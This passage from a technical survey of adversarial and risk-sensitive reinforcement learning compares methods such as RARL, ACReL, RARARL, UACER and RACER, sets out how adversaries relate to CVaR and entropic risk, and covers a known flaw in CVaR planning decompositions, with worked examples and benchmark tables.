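*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an ensemble of critics to QARL for each player. A changing opponent makes a critic's estimates erratic, and averaging several critics reduces the errors. UACER also uses disagreement between the critics to encourage exploration, then gives it less weight later so that training can settle. It performed better and was more stable than QARL on several simulated robots. QARL's curriculum had therefore left some instability, part of which came from the critics. *Robust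 Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains with RACER, a method from the same group that weakens the adversary in dangerous states.

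## How an adversary makes an agent risk-averse

When joint training succeeds, the agent has prepared for an opponent rather than for average luck. For certain adversaries, this is exactly equivalent to risk aversion, because the policy that does best against the adversary also maximises a risk measure when no adversary is present. These adversaries make unlucky events more probable rather than pushing the robot, and either a penalty or a cap limits how far they can change the probabilities.

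### One gamble, two adversaries

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure return of 6 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The gamble's mean return is 7, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it.

Now let an adversary replace the probabilities p of the outcomes with probabilities p̂ of its own. For this it pays the agent (1/η) KL(p̂ ‖ p), so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. The adversary minimises

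Σ p̂ R + (1/η) KL(p̂ ‖ p),

summed over the outcomes. To find the minimum, define a third set of probabilities,

p* = p exp(−ηR) / Z, where Z = E[exp(−ηR)] makes them add up to one.

Taking logarithms and solving for R gives R = −(1/η) [ln(p*/p) + ln Z]. Substituting this for R turns the adversary's objective into

−(1/η) ln Z + (1/η) KL(p̂ ‖ p*).

The adversary cannot affect the first term. The second is zero if p̂ = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the adversary's best choice. This leaves only the first term, −(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηR)], which is the entropic risk of the gamble.

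The adversary for CVaR can change the probabilities of outcomes without penalty, but only up to a limit. To produce the CVaR of the worst fraction q, it can multiply each outcome's probability by any factor up to 1/q, as long as the new probabilities add up to one. It minimizes the expected return by applying the full factor to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on. The new probabilities add up to one once these outcomes have a total original probability of q, so all better outcomes get probability zero. The expected return is then the average over the worst fraction q, which is the definition of CVaR.

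| Adversary | Probability of −20 | Expected return | Payment to the agent | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| KL price, η = 0.1 | 0.69 | −10.72 | 10.04 | −0.68 |
| Factor of at most 5 (CVaR, worst 20%) | 0.50 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The sure return is worth 6 in every row because an adversary that changes probabilities cannot harm a certain outcome. The agent therefore declines the gamble against either adversary. It would also do so against much weaker ones, switching to the sure 6 once η exceeds about 0.021 or the cap on the factor exceeds 4/3 (the worst 75%).

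The two adversaries respond differently to the size of a loss. If the bad outcome were −40 instead of −20, the capped adversary would still raise that outcome's probability to 0.5, for a value of −15. The penalized adversary would raise it to 0.94, because a larger loss justifies a larger penalty, and the value would fall to −17.6.

Neither adversary can cause an event whose original probability was zero. The KL penalty for such an event is infinite, and multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. If a simulated robot never slips in training, neither adversary can prepare it for slipping.

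*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) starts from a general theorem that covers both cases. The theorem gives three conditions that a risk measure meets exactly when it equals the minimum, over changed probabilities, of the expected return plus some penalty for the change. First, if one return is never lower than another, the risk measure must not give it a lower score. Second, adding a fixed amount to every outcome must raise the score by that amount. Third, a weighted average of two returns must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores.

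The mean minus a multiple of the variance fails the first condition because it can score one gait below another that never does better. An adversary of this kind therefore cannot exactly reproduce that objective or a penalty on the variance across an ensemble of critics.

### Noise and pushes in linear systems

Control engineers knew of this duality long before adversarial training. According to *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023), Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential criterion for decision processes, and Jacobson brought it into control. Jacobson's 1973 paper related the criterion to games, and Whittle published a book on risk-sensitive control in 1990.

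The system x′ = 0.5x + w from the previous section shows the connection. There, w was an adversary's push at a price of g²w². Now let w be normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ², and let the cost per step be x², with no adversary. A risk-averse designer evaluates the system by (1/η) ln E[exp(η × total cost)]. If this equals px² plus a term that does not depend on x, averaging the exponential over the noise gives

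p = 1 + 0.25p / (1 − 2ησ²p).

With g² = 1/(2ησ²), this is the adversary's equation from the previous section, so random noise under risk aversion η has the same effect on the agent's objective as deliberate pushes penalized with weight g². The two match because shifting the mean of the noise by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²), and multiplying that by 1/η gives g²m², the penalty on a push of size m.

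For noise of variance 1, η = 0.056 corresponds to g = 3, and p rises from 1.33 to 1.42. The adversary's problem had no solution for g below 2, where the adversary is too strong. This corresponds to η above 0.125, where the agent is too risk-averse because the expected exponential grows without limit and the designer has no finite cost to minimise. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) derives such a limit on risk aversion for linear systems over a fixed number of steps.

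*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) states that, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, every achievable H-infinity bound on the effect of disturbances except the smallest has a matching risk-averse problem and a matching zero-sum game. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) notes that the game and the risk-averse problem have the same optimal controller. In this setting, then, Morimoto and Doya's disturber makes an agent risk-averse in the exact sense. The correspondence holds only if the noise is normally distributed and the adversary can push only where noise already acts.

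### A budget for a whole episode

CVaR needs a different rule when chance affects many steps. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) let the adversary multiply the next-state probabilities by factors at every step, as long as the product of these factors along any trajectory is at most B. They proved that the worst expected return under this rule equals the CVaR of the worst fraction 1/B of returns.

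This holds because the adversary multiplies each trajectory's probability by the product of its factors along that trajectory. The budget therefore caps the change for whole trajectories, just as the cap of 5 did for the outcomes of the gamble. The adversary can reach every permitted change only if its factors can depend on the history of the episode.

Suppose the agent plays the gamble three times and the adversary has a budget of 5. If the adversary uses the whole budget in the first round, it raises the probability of a loss from 0.1 to 0.5. If the agent then loses, the budget falls to 1 and the adversary can do nothing more. If the agent wins, the budget rises to 9, because the adversary multiplied the probability of winning by only 0.56. Over the three rounds, the adversary can raise the average loss probability to at most 0.38 per round, and the CVaR of the total return is −4.35.

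Chow and colleagues tested a planning algorithm for this criterion on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A vehicle received a penalty of 1 per move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. After planning, the researchers shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. In 400 runs on 20 such maps, the plan optimized for the lowest average penalty failed more than 120 times, while the plan optimized for the worst 11% of outcomes failed 5 times. On successful runs, the risk-averse plan's penalty was only 4% higher.

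The theorem does not guarantee this robustness. On the original map, entering a free cell never causes a crash, so changing the probabilities cannot reproduce the effect of an obstacle that has moved there. The cautious plan passed the test because it kept away from obstacles in general.

### Risk of the whole return and risk at each step

A designer can instead apply a risk measure at every step, treating the risk-adjusted value of the next state as a reward. In three rounds of the gamble, applying CVaR at each step gives −5 per round, or −15 in total, compared with −4.35 for the CVaR of the whole return. Over ten rounds, the stepwise total is −50 and the whole-return CVaR is 27.3. The whole-return measure accounts for the fact that wins in some rounds tend to offset losses in others. The stepwise measure gives the adversary a new budget of 5 in every round, so the worst outcome can occur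 each time.

Without discounting, entropic risk is the same whether it is calculated step by step or on the total return. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so both calculations give −2.03 for three independent rounds. With discounting, they agree only if η shrinks as described in the first section. If η is fixed, the stepwise calculation penalizes late risks more than the entropic risk of the discounted return does.

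The stepwise version has the advantage of being consistent over time, meaning that a plan that looks best now still looks best later. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only measures built step by step have this property. An agent that optimises the CVaR of the whole return may need to know how much reward it has already collected, because earlier luck changes which outcomes belong to the worst 20%.

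Stepwise risk also corresponds to a simpler game. Zhang, Hu and Li define the value of a policy as

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ × (risk-adjusted value of V at the next state)].

They proved that this equals the value of a robust decision process in which an adversary chooses the next-state probabilities at each step and incurs a penalty for deviating from the original ones. With entropic risk, the penalty is a KL divergence. If the penalty is zero for deviations up to a limit and infinite beyond it, the result is the ordinary robust problem with a set U of possible dynamics. The adversary does not need to track a budget, and both sides have optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

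In this definition, the agent averages over its own random choice of action and applies the risk measure only to the system's response. Qu and colleagues train cooperating agents and apply the same KL penalty to a partner's actions instead.

Zhang, Hu and Li also use the equivalence to derive policy gradients for both problems, and they prove that exact gradient steps reach the best policy when the states and actions are few enough to list. Estimating these gradients from samples is harder, because the formula weights states by how often they occur under the adversary's dynamics, while the recorded data come from the original dynamics. For entropic risk, they therefore learn the expected exponential of the next value directly, without training an adversary.

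### ACReL, a trained adversary with a budget

Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, turned Chow and colleagues' adversary into a second learner. Their method, Adversarial CVaR Reinforcement Learning (ACReL), runs each step as follows:

1. The agent observes the state and chooses an action.
2. The adversary sees the probabilities of the next states and its remaining budget. It multiplies each probability by a factor no larger than that budget.
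3. The simulator draws the next state from the altered probabilities, and the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward.
4. The algorithm divides the budget by the factor that the adversary had applied to the state that occurred.

According to the accompanying theorem, the agent's policy at an equilibrium with starting budget B maximises the CVaR over the worst fraction 1/B of outcomes. If training stops at a point where neither player can gain more than ε relative to the equilibrium value, the agent's CVaR is within ε of the best possible. A designer who cares about the worst 4% of outcomes would therefore set B = 25. The method needs a simulator that exposes its transition probabilities and lets the adversary change them.

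Godbout and colleagues also present a proof that training converges, but it assumes convex rewards and transitions. In the supporting lemma, the return is convex in the agent's policy and concave in the adversary's, but a maximising agent and a minimising adversary require the reverse. The practical version gives the adversary two PPO updates for each update of the agent.

The researchers tested ACReL on a small grid where the shortest route to the goal runs beside lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching lava and −0.035 for each step. With probability 0.1, the simulator replaced the agent's move with a random one, and the adversary could alter these probabilities. If a random move is equally likely in all four directions, the chance of slipping in one particular direction is 0.025. With a budget of 25, the adversary can raise this chance to 0.625. With a budget of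 100, it can make one such slip certain and still have 2.5 of the budget left for later.

As the budget grew from 1 to 25 and 100, the agents took routes farther from the lava. Godbout and colleagues compared these routes with those of IQN-CVaR, a method that learns the whole distribution of returns and needs no adversary. At a budget of 25, ACReL's routes were closer than IQN-CVaR's to the supposedly optimal one. At budgets of 1 and 100, both methods were slightly too cautious.

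ACReL also failed less often. In 4 of its 30 runs, the agent learned to waste the episode against a wall, compared with 14 of 30 for IQN-CVaR after the same five million steps and 7 of 30 after ten million. However, an ACReL run took about three hours, while a five-million-step IQN-CVaR run took about one. The task is small, so the results support ACReL as a workable method but don't establish that it is better than IQN-CVaR.

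The adversary used most of its budget at the start, where the agent is close to the lava. If this failed, the agent often continued undisturbed. In other episodes, the adversary kept some budget for the end of the route, where the agent must approach the lava again to reach the goal. In the safe middle part, it lowered the chance of a random move below the natural 10%.

Godbout and colleagues interpret this restraint as a way to recover budget, which is true only in a limited sense. Suppose the adversary halves the probability of a random move, from 0.1 to 0.05. If the random move happens anyway, the budget doubles. In the other 95% of cases, the budget falls by about 5%, so the two effects cancel on average. The adversary can move budget from likely events to unlikely ones, but whatever factors it chooses, the expected budget after a step is never higher than before it.

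### Does a force limit act as a CVaR level?

Pinto and colleagues took RARL's maximum force to represent the CVaR fraction but gave no rule for converting one into the other, and Godbout and colleagues call the link informal.

A simple example shows why no general rule can match an adversary's force limit to an average over the worst cases. A robot is pushed sideways by an unknown force that is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If the return is minus the size of the force, the worst 20% of cases average −0.9, and an adversary with a force limit of 0.9 produces the same return. If instead the robot falls only when the size of the force exceeds 0.95, with a return of −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, it falls in 5% of cases and the worst 20% average −0.25. An adversary with a limit of 0.9 then has no effect, while any limit above 0.95 lets it make the robot fall every time, so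 no force limit gives a return of −0.25.

RARL's limit also resets at every step, so it resembles stepwise risk more than the CVaR of a whole episode. The adversary's forces can cause motions that never occur in the original simulator. Even in a simulator without randomness, where there is no chance variation for CVaR to measure, a weak push can lower the return.

Pinto and colleagues are right about the direction of the effect, since a higher force limit can only lower the return the agent can guarantee. A designer cannot interpret a force limit in newtons as protection against the worst 10% of outcomes, but RARL can prepare an agent for pushes and friction that an adversary restricted to changing probabilities could never produce.

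### A flaw in planning for CVaR

Chow and colleagues' planning algorithm stores, for every state s and tail fraction y, a value V(s, y) that should be the best achievable CVaR. With returns in place of costs, its Bellman equation is

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

The adversary's factors ξ cannot exceed 1/y, where y is the current tail fraction, and the tail fraction becomes yξ(s′) at the next state s′. Chow and colleagues claimed that this equation gives the best policy for every tail fraction at once, and many later methods relied on it.

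Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the claim is false. In their counterexample, a fair coin sends the agent to state 1 or state 2. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and pays 100 with probability 0.6. The agent aims to maximise the CVaR over the worst 50% of outcomes.

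If the agent chooses the sure 0, the worst half consists of all visits to state 1, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the −50 return, which has probability 0.2, and returns of 10 for the remaining 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error comes from the order of moves, so a finer grid of tail fractions does not remove it. In the calculation, the adversary first sets a probability z of reaching state 1, and the agent then chooses an action that can depend on z. If the agent always took the sure 0, the adversary would set z to 1, and if it always gambled, the adversary would set z to 0.4. But the agent can gamble when z is above 0.6 and play safe when it is below, so the adversary's best choice is z = 0.6, which gives a value of 4. Because z exists only in the calculation, the real agent has to settle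 on one way of acting in state 1, and the adversary then picks the z that is worst for it.

Godbout and Durand (2025) proved in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the calculated value is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. In a three-action variant of the same problem, the best policies for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of outcomes all reach state 1 with an internal tail fraction of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. No single policy that depends only on the state and this fraction can therefore be optimal for all three. They advise training a separate policy for each level of risk.

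The flaw affects the claims of optimality in Chow and colleagues' paper and in several later ones that Hau and colleagues list, including work by Chapman, Rigter, and Ding and Feinberg with their co-authors. It leaves three other results intact:

- The duality itself holds, including the theorem on the budget.
- The decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the tail fraction.
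- Methods that add the reward collected so far to the state remain correct. They use the formula with a threshold c from the first section, in which the policy and c both maximise, so the order does not matter.

The measured results of the map experiment are also still valid because they are counts of actual failures, but the cautious plan may not have been the best one. The supposedly optimal routes in ACReL's lava test came from Chow and colleagues' method, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than it seemed.

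The counterexample also shows a gap in ACReL's theorem. If the adversary may reweight the coin and the agent must choose a fixed action, the game has no equilibrium, because the agent can guarantee 0 while the adversary can only limit it to 4. If the agent may randomise, an equilibrium exists in which it gambles 10% of the time, and the game's value is 4. The true CVaR of this policy is −1.4, worse than always playing safe. The game's value differs from the CVaR because ACReL's adversary can change the probabilities of the system's responses but not those of the agent's random choices, which also contribute to the risk. For a deterministic policy, the expected return against its worst adversary equals its CVaR.

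### Robustness from entropy alone

An agent may gain some robustness without a trained adversary. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that entropy regularisation, the bonus for randomness in soft actor-critic, implicitly trains the agent against an adversary that changes the rewards.

Suppose this adversary sees the agent's policy π in a single state with n actions, then changes the reward of each action a by −α ln(nπ(a)). This lowers the reward of actions the agent chooses more often than chance and raises the reward of those it chooses less often. The agent's expected reward is then E[r] + αH(π) − α ln n, which is the entropy-regularised objective minus a constant. The adversary's change is also the most harmful one possible under a limit on how far it may lower rewards across all actions. With two actions and α = 1, an agent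 that always picks the same action loses 0.69, one that picks it 90% of the time loses 0.37, and one that chooses evenly loses nothing.

Such an agent is not risk-averse, because it compares only the mean rewards of its options. Given the choice between the gamble worth 7 on average and the sure 6, it takes the gamble 73% of the time at α = 1. Entropy protects the agent against errors in the rewards for the actions it favours, but not against an unlucky outcome from the gamble.

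*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the link between regularisation and uncertain rewards to derive a policy gradient for the robust problem. The agent can estimate this gradient from the ordinary simulator, whereas earlier robust gradients depended on the states the agent would visit under the worst-case dynamics.

For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee is weaker and more roundabout. To do well on a reward r under altered dynamics, the agent must train with entropy regularisation on a different, pessimistic reward:

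(1/T) ln r + (entropy of the next state),

where T is the number of steps and r must be positive. The regularised return on this reward then gives a lower bound on the return under the worst dynamics within a certain budget. The logarithm adds caution about outcomes, since it penalises low rewards more than it favours high ones. The adversary can spend its budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With a finite set of actions, the budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so a more random policy has a guarantee against a wider range of dynamics.

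The guarantee is a lower bound, which may lie far below the true worst case. Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowledge of the system's randomness, unless that randomness is the same everywhere and drops out as a constant. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and that robustness appears only at fairly high temperatures. The result is therefore a possible but unproven explanation for the robustness of Haarnoja and colleagues' walking robot.

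In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, and the researchers then placed an obstacle in the way. A policy from ordinary reinforcement learning always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The entropy-regularised policy had learned many routes and often got past. It did not detect the obstacle or steer around it, so its success depended on how many of its routes the obstacle left open.

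## Adding risk terms to the agent's or the adversary's objective

An adversary that alters probabilities makes the agent risk-averse even though the agent's objective has no risk term. Other methods add a risk term to the objective of one or both players. Their designers disagree about whether the adversary should attack more or less strongly when the agent is already in danger.

### RARARL: variance across an ensemble of critics

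RARL's adversary lowers the average return, so a rare crash matters only through its effect on that average. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by adding a risk term to both players' objectives. The method, RARARL, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q for each of a small set of actions. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

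Each player in RARARL has ten critics, called heads, which share most of one network but learn from different random selections of the recorded steps. The variance across the heads serves as the measure of risk. When the players choose actions during training, they rank them by

for the agent: Q(s, a) − λ Var[Q¹(s, a), …, Q¹⁰(s, a)],

for the adversary: Q_adv(s, a) + λ Var[Q_adv¹(s, a), …, Q_adv¹⁰(s, a)].

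The adversary's critics predict the negative of the agent's reward. The weight λ was 0.1 for both players.

Suppose a car can keep to its lane or cut a corner, and there are only five heads. For simplicity, let the adversary's heads give the same estimates as the agent's with the sign reversed.

| | Keep to the lane | Cut the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of the five heads | 5.5, 6, 6, 6, 6.5 | −2, 8, 9, 10, 10 |
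| Mean | 6 | 7 |
| Variance | 0.1 | 20.8 |
| Agent's score | 5.99 | 4.92 |
| Adversary's score | −5.99 | −4.92 |

Based on mean predicted return alone, the agent would cut the corner, and an adversary in control of the car would keep to the lane. With the risk terms, the agent keeps to the lane and the adversary cuts the corner, because one head predicts that cutting it will end in disaster. The adversary chooses this action even though it gives the agent more return on average.

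The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, because the variance grows with the square of that scale. If every estimate in the table were ten times smaller and λ stayed the same, cutting the corner would score 0.68 and keeping to the lane 0.60, so the agent would switch to cutting the corner.

### Results in a driving simulator

Pan and colleagues tested RARARL in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the agent sees camera images and chooses among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. It earns small rewards for speed along the road and receives a reward of −2.5 whenever the car is stuck or damaged. The agent controls the car for ten steps, then the adversary takes full control for one. The agent drives alone for the first 550,000 steps because it never earned any reward when the researchers introduced the adversary too early.

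The table gives the average catastrophe reward per episode, which counts only the −2.5 penalties. A value of −4.0 means an average of 1.6 penalised steps per episode, and −0.1 means an average of one penalised step every 25 episodes.

| Training | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
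| Ensemble, random disturbance, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, risk terms (RARARL) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In tests against a trained adversary, the risk term made almost no difference for agents trained with random disturbances (−2.1 and −2.0). For agents trained with a learned adversary, it cut the penalty from −1.0 to −0.1. But RARARL adds a risk term to both players at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a more cautious agent from that of a more dangerous adversary. The table also averages each method's best results and gives no measure of variation.

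RARARL's risk term only changes which actions the players try during training, and so which situations the agent learns about. The targets that train the agent's heads contain no variance penalty, and in the tests the agent ranks actions by the mean of its heads, without the risk term. The low crash rate is therefore evidence for this way of collecting experience, not for a policy that maximises a risk measure.

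### Bad luck or ignorance

Each head estimates an expected return, so with enough data the heads' estimates should converge, however widely the returns themselves vary. The gamble between 10 and −20 from the previous section has a mean of 7 and a variance of 81. If each head averages n separate tries, the variance across heads is about 81/n. At λ = 0.1 the agent scores the gamble at 7 − 8.1/n, so it prefers a sure 6 for the first eight tries and gambles after that. An agent that penalized the variance of the return itself would score the gamble at −1.1 and always decline it.

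Statisticians call uncertainty from lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from chance aleatoric. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to measure both at once. Each of their networks predicts the distribution of returns as a list of quantiles. The epistemic part is the variance of each quantile across networks, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance between the quantiles after averaging each one over the networks. The two parts add up to the total variance.

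Suppose one network predicts that the return is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and another predicts 2 or 12. The epistemic part of the variance is 1. The averaged outcomes are 1 and 11, so the aleatoric part is 25. RARARL's heads would output only the means, 5 and 7. The variance of those means is 1, which leaves out the aleatoric part and therefore nearly all of the risk.

Clements and colleagues tested the distinction on a small grid beside a cliff. The path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, but wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off a ledge tile. The safe path always returned 4. Agents that subtracted an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safe path. Agents that used the plain variance of one network's quantiles took longer to find it and fell more often, because early in training that variance also includes uncertainty from lack of data. A RARARL agent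 with plenty of data would walk along the ledge, since its heads would all estimate the return at 4.8.

Disagreement between heads still partly reflects chance. For the same amount of data, heads disagree more about an action whose outcomes vary widely. A second learner adds to the disagreement because its behaviour is random and keeps changing. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) therefore notes that when several agents learn together, an ensemble's disagreement mixes uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from limited data. In RARARL, disagreement may also persist because the agent avoids the actions the heads disagree about and so collects little data on them.

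*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that risk from uncertainty about the model matters more for reinforcement learning than risk from chance within a known model. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) covers both kinds for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It trains an ensemble of models of the system, draws simulated transitions from them and applies one risk measure to the result. This penalises an action if the models disagree about it or if its outcome varies by chance.

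In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021) build on RARARL. They keep its ensemble but treat chance separately, by applying a concave utility function to each prediction error so that bad surprises change the estimates more than good ones. In their single-agent version, all the Q-tables converge to the same risk-averse values, so the variance across tables disappears but the aversion to chance remains. They also prove that a two-player version converges to an equilibrium, under assumptions that they say may not hold in practice. Neither their practical two-player algorithm nor RARARL has a convergence guarantee.

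### UACER: optimism where critics disagree

UACER gives critic disagreement the opposite sign in the agent's objective. Each player has five critics, and Wu and colleagues combine them as

Q = mean + β(n) × standard deviation, with β(n) = 0.85 exp(−3n/N) + 0.15,

where n is the current training iteration and N the total number. The bonus β falls from 1 at the start to 0.19 at the end. This combined value replaces soft actor-critic's minimum of two critics, both in the critics' targets and in the policy update. If the five critics estimate 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the combined value is 7.58 at the start and 6.30 at the end, whereas the minimum would be 4.

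Wu and colleagues argue that an agent under attack already struggles to learn, and that low estimates would also lead it to discard good actions. In their tests, every pessimistic variant did worse on all four tasks, whether it subtracted the standard deviation or took the lowest of the five critics' estimates. Replacing the optimistic formula with a minimum reduced performance more than removing either of the method's other two components. Adding critics improved performance up to about five, after which it levelled off or declined.

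The critics also need to differ, so UACER gives them different random starting weights and activation functions. A theorem is meant to show that, if each critic is unbiased, the combined estimate is within 0.15 standard deviations of the true value on average. But the proof assumes that the mean of the five critics equals the true value. With independent, normally distributed errors, that mean alone is off by about 0.36 standard deviations on average, so the bound does not hold.

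The experimental results are stronger. After training, the researchers froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it, with five runs per method. On Hopper-Hop, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, UACER's average return was 96.6, and no other method exceeded 15.2. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole and earns reward only when it succeeds, UACER scored 334.8 and QARL 111.4. The standard deviation between runs was 189 for QARL and 7 for UACER.

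UACER also had the smallest average drop in performance between successive evaluations on three of the four tasks. On Cheetah-Run, where a two-legged robot must run, its average drop of 7.7% was larger than every other method's except QARL's.

### RACER: an adversary that avoids danger

Like UACER, RACER builds on QARL, but its risk term depends on the robot's physical state rather than on the critics. The adversary's reward is

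r_a = −(r_p + R(s)),

where r_p is the agent's reward and R(s) measures how far the robot is beyond certain danger thresholds. For the two-legged Walker, R(s) is a weighted sum of three terms: how far the torso is below a height of 1.2, how far it is from fully upright, and how far the speed is above 2. Wu and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training.

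Suppose a steady walk earns the agent 0.6 per step, and a hard push topples the robot, which reduces the agent's reward to 0 and raises R(s) to 0.9. The push would raise the reward of RARL's adversary from −0.6 to 0. RACER's adversary is also penalized for R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the same push would lower its reward from −0.6 to −0.9. It does better with a mild push that slows the robot and reduces the agent's reward to 0.4 without putting the robot in danger. Because the penalty applies for as long as the robot is in danger, the adversary has a reason both to keep it out of dangerous states and to let it recover from them.

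The speed term does not fit this purpose well. In a task that rewards running, it penalises the adversary whenever the agent runs fast, which adds to the adversary's incentive to slow the robot down.

RACER's other addition concerns the two critics of soft actor-critic. Their minimum lies below their average by half the gap between them, so an attack that drives the critics apart also pushes the estimate down. UACER responds by adding a bonus for disagreement, whereas RACER penalises the disagreement itself. To each player's critic loss it adds

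λ × (q₀ − q₁)² / (4S),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is their average size and λ is 0.0001.

This penalty looks too weak to matter. A reward of 0.5 per step gives critic values of about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. At that size, a gap between the critics changes each of them about two million times less than a prediction error of the same size. The results also followed no pattern as λ varied. On Hopper-Stand, where the one-legged robot must stay upright, the average return under changed conditions was 93 at λ = 0, 67 at 0.00001, 132 at 0.0001, 88 at 0.001 and 122 at 0.01. Differences between random seeds could explain this variation. An ablation found that each component improved performance, with the risk term speeding up early learning and the critic penalty making training steadier, but the published formula makes the steadier training hard to explain.

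### The comparison of six methods

Wu and colleagues compared RACER with five methods on four tasks, using five seeds each. The table gives the average return against a new adversary trained on the frozen agent, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last row adds results from the UACER paper for the two tasks that both papers used.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
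|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (no adversary in the test) | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 119.1 ± 159.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233.3 ± 41.5 | 135.0 ± 215.4 | 227.4 ± 54.1 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229.1 ± 23.9 | 144.0 ± 70.9 | 192.5 ± 14.1 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
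| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | – | 312.6 ± 30.4 | – |

RACER has the highest average of the six methods on every task, but its lead over QARL is always smaller than one standard deviation of QARL's results. With five seeds, gaps this small could be due to chance. On Hopper-Stand, RACER's standard deviation is as large as its average. RACER's advantage over CAT on the two running tasks is clearer.

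RACER under attack did at least as well as soft actor-critic did without an adversary. Soft actor-critic was both trained and tested without one, so its scores do not measure how it performs under attack.

The RACER experiments did not include UACER, but the two papers report identical results for RARL, MixedNE-LD, CAT and QARL on Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, so their scores on these tasks are comparable. UACER scores 42 points higher than RACER on Walker-Run, with much less variation, and is level with it on Cheetah-Run. The UACER paper calls the ± figures standard errors, but they must be standard deviations, because some are larger than the corresponding mean, which is impossible for the standard error of five non-negative returns.

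No independent group has yet compared these methods. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 algorithms under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The collection includes RARL but not RARARL, UACER or RACER. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, though both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

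### How hard to press in dangerous states

Pan and colleagues want the adversary to seek crashes because they are otherwise too rare for the agent to learn to avoid them. In their simulator, a single bad action seldom causes a crash. A crash usually takes many steps of steering in one direction, which random disturbances almost never produce.

In RACER, Wu and colleagues use a risk term to restrain the adversary, because a robot that is already falling learns little from another push. Under ordinary adversarial training, their Walker spent much of its time with a low, tilted torso and almost no speed. With the risk term, its states clustered around steady movement.

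An ablation on Walker-Run compared agents trained against three adversaries: one that weakened its attacks in dangerous states, one that strengthened them there, and one that ignored the danger. Weakening attacks in dangerous states gave clearly higher returns and less variation between seeds than either alternative. Strengthening them severely destabilised training and lowered the final return. This favours RACER's side of the dispute, although the ablation covers only one task.

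The driving results are weaker evidence for the other side, because they show that risk terms for both players reduced crashes but not what would have happened if the adversary had eased off near a crash. Pan and colleagues also restrain their adversary by letting it control only one step in eleven and introducing it only after the agent can drive. They delay it for much the same reason that Wu and colleagues give for weakening theirs: an agent that always fails has nothing to learn from.

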